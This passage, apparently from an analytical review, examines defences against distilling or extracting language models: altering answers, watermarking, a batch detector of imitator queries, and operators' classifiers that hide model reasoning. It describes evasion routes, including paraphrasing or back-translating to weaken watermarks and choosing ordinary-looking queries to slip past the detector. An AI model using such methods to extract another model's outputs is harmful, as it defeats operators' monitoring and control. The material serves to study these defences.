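Jiang tested nine simpler defences in *DistillGuard*, all of which alter an answer after the teacher has written it. Three used a second model to paraphrase the answers, each at a different strength. Another three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Two cut the answers short, at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the last removed the working and left only the final answer.

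The table gives five of the ten conditions. The second column shows the accuracy customers would get from the defended teacher, calculated from Jiang's figures for how much each defence lowers accuracy.

| Defence | Teacher, mathematics | Copy, mathematics | Copy, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 72.2% | 69.4% | 90.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 60.0% | 66.6% | 93.9% |
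| Limit of 512 tokens | 68.2% | 64.4% | 93.3% |
| Working removed | 12.6% | 31.4% | 93.9% |

Most of these defences harm customers more than imitators. When the operator gave wrong answers to 30% of the prompts, customers' maths accuracy fell by 18 points and the copy's by about one. Paraphrasing at full strength broke some of the teacher's programs, lowering its programming score from 98.8% to about 87%. The copies' programming scores differ by no more than six of the 164 test problems, so the apparent improvements in those scores mean little.

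Removing the reasoning from answers was the only defence that seriously damaged the copy, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming is different because a program already contains the reasoning that solves the problem. An imitator interested mainly in programming would therefore lose little.

The fall in the teacher's own score to 12.6% is odd, because deleting its working after it has solved a problem should not make the final answer less accurate. The low score suggests that the deletion often destroyed the answer too, or left it in a form that the test did not accept. If so, the student learned from damaged answers, and the result may exaggerate both how well hiding correct reasoning protects the teacher and how much it harms the teacher's answers. Commercial models that reason in private still give customers a usable answer.

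Jiang's imitator also used the simplest possible method, asking each question once and training on every answer without checking any. The teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier.

### When the imitator rewords the answers

An operator can also watermark its answers by giving the choice of words a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but the operator can test for. If a student model picks up the pattern in training, the operator can later look for it in the student's own writing. This does not slow the imitator, but it might help to prove that the student was trained on the operator's answers.

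Liu and colleagues tested three such marks and found that they often didn't survive training. One left no trace in two of the three kinds of copy. Another, called Radioactivity, gave a false positive. In a copy made with follow-up questions, its test found a pattern so strong that it would appear by chance only about 3 times in 100 million, but the result was almost the same whether or not the teacher's answers had contained the mark.

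The imitator then reworded the marked answers before training, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating them into French and back. Both methods weakened the Radioactivity signal, which was already too faint to count as evidence. The other two marks had left no usable signal in this copy to remove.

Paraphrasing lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.1 to 3.6 points, depending on the mark, and translation lowered it by 5 to 11 points. In every case, rewording also made the copy's answers less like the teacher's. An imitator that wants task accuracy could accept the loss from paraphrasing, but one that wants fidelity to the teacher would lose much of it.

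Liu and colleagues did not try rewording against antidistillation sampling or the two similar defences. Those defences also depend on the exact wording of the answers, but the published results don't show how much of their effect would remain after rewording.

### Looking for imitators in bulk traffic

A detector leaves the answers alone and tries to find the imitator, so that the operator can limit or close its account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, from June 2026, judges 1,500 queries at a time. Its software converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the whole batch with batches of past queries from honest customers. The measure of difference is

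average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the two batches contain the same mixture of queries, the result is close to zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of honest queries with each other, and therefore needs no examples of attacks.

The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest batches. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the queries came from an imitator, 93.7% of those with a tenth, and 59.0% of those with a twentieth. If an imitator sent a tenth of the queries in one batch in a thousand, and the other batches were honest, the operator would get about three false alarms for each correct one, which is manageable if a person checks them. An alarm does not show which queries came from the imitator or which account sent them.

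The detector works much less well on smaller batches. In tests on five of the 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, when an imitator sent a twentieth of the queries in each batch, the detector caught 74.4% of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of batches of 100.

The detector also needs a clean record of honest traffic. When 5% of the supposedly honest traffic came from imitators, false alarms rose to 62.7%, and the detector caught only 0.3% of new batches containing the same share of imitator traffic. An operator that has served undetected imitators for months could easily have such a contaminated record.

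An imitator can try to choose queries that look more ordinary. In a test with a film-review classifier, this reduced detection at the one-twentieth level from 84% to 70%, but the copy's accuracy also fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. An imitator whose queries are already ordinary doesn't face this trade-off, and in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues this detector missed every batch of questions from the fixed list.

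Those batches' small size is unlikely to be the main reason, because the detector caught every batch of follow-up questions at the same size. In the June tests, the imitators' queries often came from quite different material than the honest ones, such as encyclopedia text compared with film reviews. The detector apparently responds to a change of subject or style, and an imitator that asks what customers ask doesn't cause one. This agrees with the theoretical limits on monitoring queries, although the proofs of those limits concern much simpler models.

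### What operators have counted

Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. The figures cover only the traffic that Anthropic detected, and they do not show how much of the material the companies trained on or how much it helped.

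The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. That is less than half of one batch for the June detector, so an operator would have to identify related accounts before it had enough queries to judge. Anthropic had built tools to find coordinated accounts, and it tightened identity checks for the educational, research and start-up programmes that imitators had exploited most.

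Other companies have reported attacks. The Hacker News (2026) noted that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had disclosed a few weeks earlier that it had disrupted attempts to distil or extract Google's models. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted the campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning.

Anthropic has also made some answers less useful without telling the customer. In June 2026 it announced safeguards that make Claude Fable 5 less effective for people who use it to develop competing models, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted the announcement, believed these were the first silent interventions the company had made public. They are separate from the safeguards against distillation, which customers can see. One drawback, shared with adaptive misinformation, is that honest customers who trigger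 the silent safeguards by mistake get no warning.

### Hiding the reasoning

Companies have put much of their recent effort into protecting their models' hidden reasoning. Customers see at most a summary of it, but imitators have still recovered some of the reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with new restrictions.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company had reduced the data that imitators harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company counted "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). This count excludes ordinary answers and reasoning taken by imitators that Anthropic has not noticed.

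许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three layers of defence.

- **Limits on editing.** New API accounts can no longer change the earlier parts of a conversation with Anthropic's latest models.
- **Detection.** Classifiers block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.
- **Penalties.** Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since late September 2026 customers have had to pay for blocked requests.

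Limiting edits gives the operator some control over the inputs, because customers can no longer send the model whatever conversation history they like. But the operator uses this control only to keep part of the output secret, by ruling out inputs that few customers need, whereas Alice chooses questions that are hard to learn from. Charging customers for blocked requests resembles the puzzles that add computation to suspicious queries, except that customers spend money instead.

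Anthropic acknowledged that these defences have drawbacks. Some developers had to change their software, and customers still pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. The company had also given up what it called meaningful revenue, from trillions of tokens, by turning away imitators who were paying customers.

OpenAI described its own measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that the average success rate of extraction attempts in an internal test fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. This test concerned reasoning from earlier prompts in a conversation, according to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降*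 (2026), a machine-written news item.

Both results are success rates for attacks that OpenAI chose or generated itself. Real imitators may use methods that OpenAI did not test, and they can try many times. At a rate of 0.2%, about 2,000 of a million independent attempts would succeed, compared with 540,000 at the old rate. The remaining risk therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI closes the accounts involved. DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation.

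Hiding reasoning also affects honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise software agents, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Without it, a customer may discover the problem only after the agent has done damage.

### Less reasoning and worse copies

A 99% reduction in stolen reasoning does not make the copy 99% worse. As a rough indication, 许 reports that in Anthropic's own experiment, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

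On this test, an imitator that gets only summaries of the reasoning can still make a copy that scores 89% as high as one trained on the exact reasoning. O'Shei describes a similar comparison by OpenAI on programming and defensive security tasks, in which students trained on exact reasoning also did better than those trained on summaries. Neither account gives the students' scores before training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hidden part.

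Removing some of the data can have an even smaller effect. When Jagielski and colleagues copied house-number classifiers, the copies trained on 250 answers were almost as accurate as those trained on 4,000. Unlabelled images made up for the missing answers, though, and a language model's reasoning may be harder to replace. Still, an operator can learn little about the quality of a copy from a fall in the amount harvested unless it also trains student models on the remaining data, and neither company's headline figure includes that step.

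### How much distillation matters

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it used this argument to defend them. If rivals progress by copying, their success does not show that the controls have failed.

Others regard the size of distillation's contribution as an open question. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's accusations, focuses on how much performance Chinese developers gain from distilling American models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they introduce new restrictions.

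Counting exchanges can't settle this. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the traffic Anthropic reported, but the grades it got from Claude might be worth more than many ordinary answers. MiniMax collected nearly 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

Laboratory results are also only a rough guide. Students improved in experiments by Savani and colleagues when they trained on a stronger model's solutions to the right problems, but extra answers added almost nothing on the general tests in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Most of these students had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. A company with a large model, its own data and its own reinforcement learning might gain much less, or it might gain more because it can make better use of good material.

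A direct test would be to train the same large model with and without the collected answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies can do this, and they have little reason to publish the outcome. Until someone does, operators can show that they have made distillation harder, but not how much they have slowed their rivals. The defences do inconvenience customers, because they hide the model's reasoning and occasionally block requests.
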